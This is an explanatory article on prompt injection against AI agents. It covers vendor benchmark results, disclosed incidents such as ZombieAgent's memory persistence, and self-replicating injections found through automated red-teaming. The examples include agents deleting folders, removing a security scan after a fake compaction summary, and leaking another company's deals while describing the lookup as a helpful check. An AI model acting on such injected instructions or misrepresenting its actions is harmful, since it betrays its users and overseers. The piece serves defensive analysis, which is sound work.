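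To test whether Astra's jailbreak defences generalize, OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed tests from an attacker it had not used to produce training data. It also used adaptive attackers that hold long conversations and differ considerably from those in training. Astra did better than earlier models against these too, which OpenAI calls promising evidence of generalization. Neither of the card's two prompt injection tests uses the equivalent, an adaptive attacker from outside the GPT-Red family.

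A cheaper model can be less resistant to indirect injection than the flagship released a few weeks earlier. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to OpenAI's October figures. The direct score matches that of the flagship, Astra, so direct injection no longer distinguishes the two models. OpenAI has also dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models score too well on them.

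Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 more in resistance to prompt injection than in any other area of agent safety, with progress in coding, computer use and browsing. According to The Decoder, the attack success rate in a Gray Swan test after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. That 2.0% is not directly comparable with Astra's 8.5%, although both come from 15 attempts and the same security firm. The companies published separate evaluations, and the results depend on which attacks are in the set, which models people wrote them against, and which safeguards are on.

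No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios run in Anthropic's own software. If those scenarios were a random sample, up to 2.3% of all such scenarios could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence. Attackers don't choose scenarios at random, so this limit may not hold for real attacks.

Google has put more of its recent effort into defences outside the model. Future AGI's *Breaking Gemini (Defender's View)* reports that Gemini 4 Argon, generally available since October 2026, comes with real-time screening. A low attack success rate for a screened product is weak evidence of how well the model would resist attacks without the screen.

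All these results become outdated quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on November 17, less than eleven weeks after the card for GPT-6 Astra. That is a short gap between models, but spammers adapted to Hotmail's new filters within a week. The Atlas update shows that a developer can also ship a hardened version between major releases.

### Injections against real products

Security researchers have repeatedly broken commercial agents. Cross notes that EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an injection steal data without the user doing anything. In September 2026, Zenity Labs disclosed three flaws in Salesforce's Agentforce, together called SalesBleed. An attacker could put an injection in a sales enquiry form, and the agent that later read the enquiry would leak customer data. Salesforce had fixed all three flaws by August 19.

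In September 2025, the security company Radware disclosed ShadowLeak, an attack that stole data through Deep Research, ChatGPT's research agent. OpenAI's mitigations stopped that attack but left the underlying weakness in place, and Radware then found a successor called ZombieAgent. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* explains that ZombieAgent sent the data directly from ChatGPT's servers, so the user's own computer showed no sign of a breach. It also planted entries in the assistant's long-term memory, which kept the attack going after the first conversation.

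Models with good test scores can still fail. In the Gray Swan test, attackers' success rate against Claude Fable 5 was only 2.8% after 15 attempts. Reco, a company that sells security software, planted a fake internal note in a customer record and gave the record to an agent running Fable 5. The agent's prompt included an explicit rule to treat such records as data and never follow instructions in them. The agent still looked up another company's deals, as the note directed, and described the search as a helpful check before writing the user's follow-up message. Reco has a commercial interest in finding such failures, and one success doesn't establish a rate, but the case shows that a clear rule in the prompt is not always enough.

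Security researchers found all of these, and ShadowLeak came three months before OpenAI described its training routine for Atlas. None is a known case of criminals beating a model that had trained against an evolving attacker. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that the training works, because nobody outside the companies knows how many people have tried. If a company learned of five successful injections in a year, the success rate would be 1% if attackers had made 500 attempts, but one in a million if they had made five million.

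The five successful attacks the company noticed may also be a small fraction of the total, since users rarely notice a covert attack and ZombieAgent left no trace where a company would normally look. If the company notices one success in twenty, the true number is 100.

Published evidence is selective in both directions. Security firms publicize the attacks that worked and leave out the weeks of failed attempts, while developers choose which tests to report and when to disclose a weakness. Disclosure usually follows a repair, so the public record also lags behind the current state of the products.

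Real attackers choose their own targets, routes and goals, so they can try attacks that no benchmark organizer has thought of. An incident can therefore show that a defence is incomplete because its training left out a whole category of attack, such as injected text that persists in an assistant's memory. However, a year without incidents doesn't prove that a defence is complete.

### Injections that copy themselves

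In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models could fall for self-replicating prompt injections, which make an agent pass the injection on. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) dates the discovery to June 27. According to *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (CBINEWS, 2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's post, the company found the injections while using GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. It had given the attacker the extra goal of making the defender repeat the injection where others could read it.

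In the simplest example, a user asks an assistant to answer an email and book a training session. The email contains a request to reply in Spanish and to quote the whole message at the end so that a scheduling system can index it. The assistant does both, so its reply contains the same request for whoever reads it next.

Other attacks did more damage. A fake system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and copy the attack into a file. Another injection imitated the summary that an agent writes for itself when its context window is nearly full, a step called compaction. The agent then removed a security scan from a build script. In a Slack attack, a series of apparently related messages led an agent gradually further from the user's task, until it sent messages for the attacker and reposted the injection.

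The fake summary is a hard case for any rule based on where text comes from, because an agent has to trust its own notes. Those notes can be unsafe even without an attacker. Willison highlights a separate OpenAI report that some models in training wrote summaries that subverted their own later behaviour.

The email and file attacks worked on research models based on GPT-5.4-mini, and the Slack attack worked on GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools. Its examples show one agent reproducing an injection, which suggests that each step of a spreading attack is possible. They don't show an injection passing along a chain of agents, or how far one would spread among real users.

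Spread depends on two numbers. If n is the number of other agents that read each copy, and p is the chance that an agent copies the injection onward, then

new copies caused by each copy = n × p

If 20 agents read each copy and 4% pass it on, an average of 0.8 agents pass on each copy, and the outbreak soon dies out. If 30 agents read it, the average is 1.2, and the outbreak grows. A defence that sometimes fails can therefore still stop an outbreak, although it can't protect the users who are hit before the outbreak ends. Limiting how many people an agent may email without approval also helps, because fewer agents then read each copy.

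A self-replicating injection has a conserved feature, since it must get its own instructions into the agent's output. Software could check outgoing messages for long passages copied from incoming text. But email programs routinely quote earlier messages, so copying alone isn't proof of an attack, just as a script in a PDF isn't proof that the file is malicious.

OpenAI has made self-replication one of GPT-Red's goals in training future models, and expects those models to resist it better. CBINEWS raises the possibility that this training will backfire and make models copy injections more discreetly. That is speculation so far, but it is a reason to check what agents send as well as whether they recognize an attack.

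### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Permission limits are useful because they don't depend on recognizing the attack. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-support worker who can issue refunds and gift cards. Some customers will lie, and the employer expects them to fool its staff occasionally, so it limits what each worker can give away.

The benefit is easy to calculate:

expected loss = number of attempts × chance of success × loss per success

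Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts on a refund agent that can pay out up to $10,000 per refund. If training has cut their success rate to 0.2%, the expected loss is at most $20,000. If someone then finds an unfamiliar strategy that works half the time, that maximum rises to $5 million. With a limit of $50 per refund, the two maximums are $100 and $25,000. The limit reduces the maximum expected loss by a factor of 200 whether or not the model's training generalizes.

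A $50 limit on each refund the agent issues also makes attacks less profitable. If each attempt costs one cent, an attacker breaks even at one success in 5,000 attempts, compared with one in 100,000 when a success is worth $1,000. An agent that fails 0.2% of the time, or once in 500 attempts, would still be profitable to attack, so a company would also want to limit how many refunds the agent can issue in a day.

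For the same reason, OpenAI advises Atlas users to run the agent in logged-out mode when a task doesn't need their accounts, and otherwise to log in only to the sites the task needs. An agent with no access to the user's email can't send a resignation letter from it, however persuasive the injection is. The agent in Reco's test could not have looked up another company's deals if it had been able to read only the record of the customer it was writing to.

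OpenAI also advises users to give specific instructions and avoid telling the agent to take "whatever action is needed". Ma and colleagues' results support this advice, since their injections succeeded about three times as often when the user left the choice of action to a document.

Confirmation steps cover actions that an agent must sometimes take. Atlas is designed to ask before it sends an email or completes a purchase. A user who wanted an out-of-office reply would presumably refuse to approve a resignation letter. Confirmation helps less when the attacker changes a detail of something the user expects, such as the account number on a real invoice. People who approve dozens of harmless requests a day may also stop reading them.

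OpenAI measured the effect of telling its models when to ask for approval. It tested them in realistic email, messaging and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. The tests covered harmful mistakes in general, not just injections, and the figures below are rates of unintended outcomes.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no confirmation policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no confirmation policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
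|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leak of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy made a large difference to the weaker model and a small one to Astra, which was already more careful. It worked best for transactions, where there is an obvious moment to stop and ask. It had no measurable effect on Astra's data leaks, perhaps because data can leave in a message that looks routine.

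This policy is only an instruction to the model, so an injection that takes over the model might also make it skip asking for approval. A limit enforced by ordinary software doesn't have that weakness. For example, if the payment system blocks any transfer the user hasn't approved, manipulating the model doesn't remove that check.

Google has tried a check called the User Alignment Critic, which Gizmodo describes as a separate model that compares an agent's plan with the user's request but never reads the third-party content. Attackers therefore can't address the critic directly, as they could with PIGuard and other filters they beat. Their remaining option is to make the agent propose a harmful plan that looks like a reasonable way to do the user's task.

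All these limits make an agent less useful. A refund agent with a $50 limit has to pass larger claims to a person, and a logged-out browser can't check the user's bookings. How much access a developer gives an agent therefore depends partly on how much they trust its training to hold up against attacks that nobody has tried yet.
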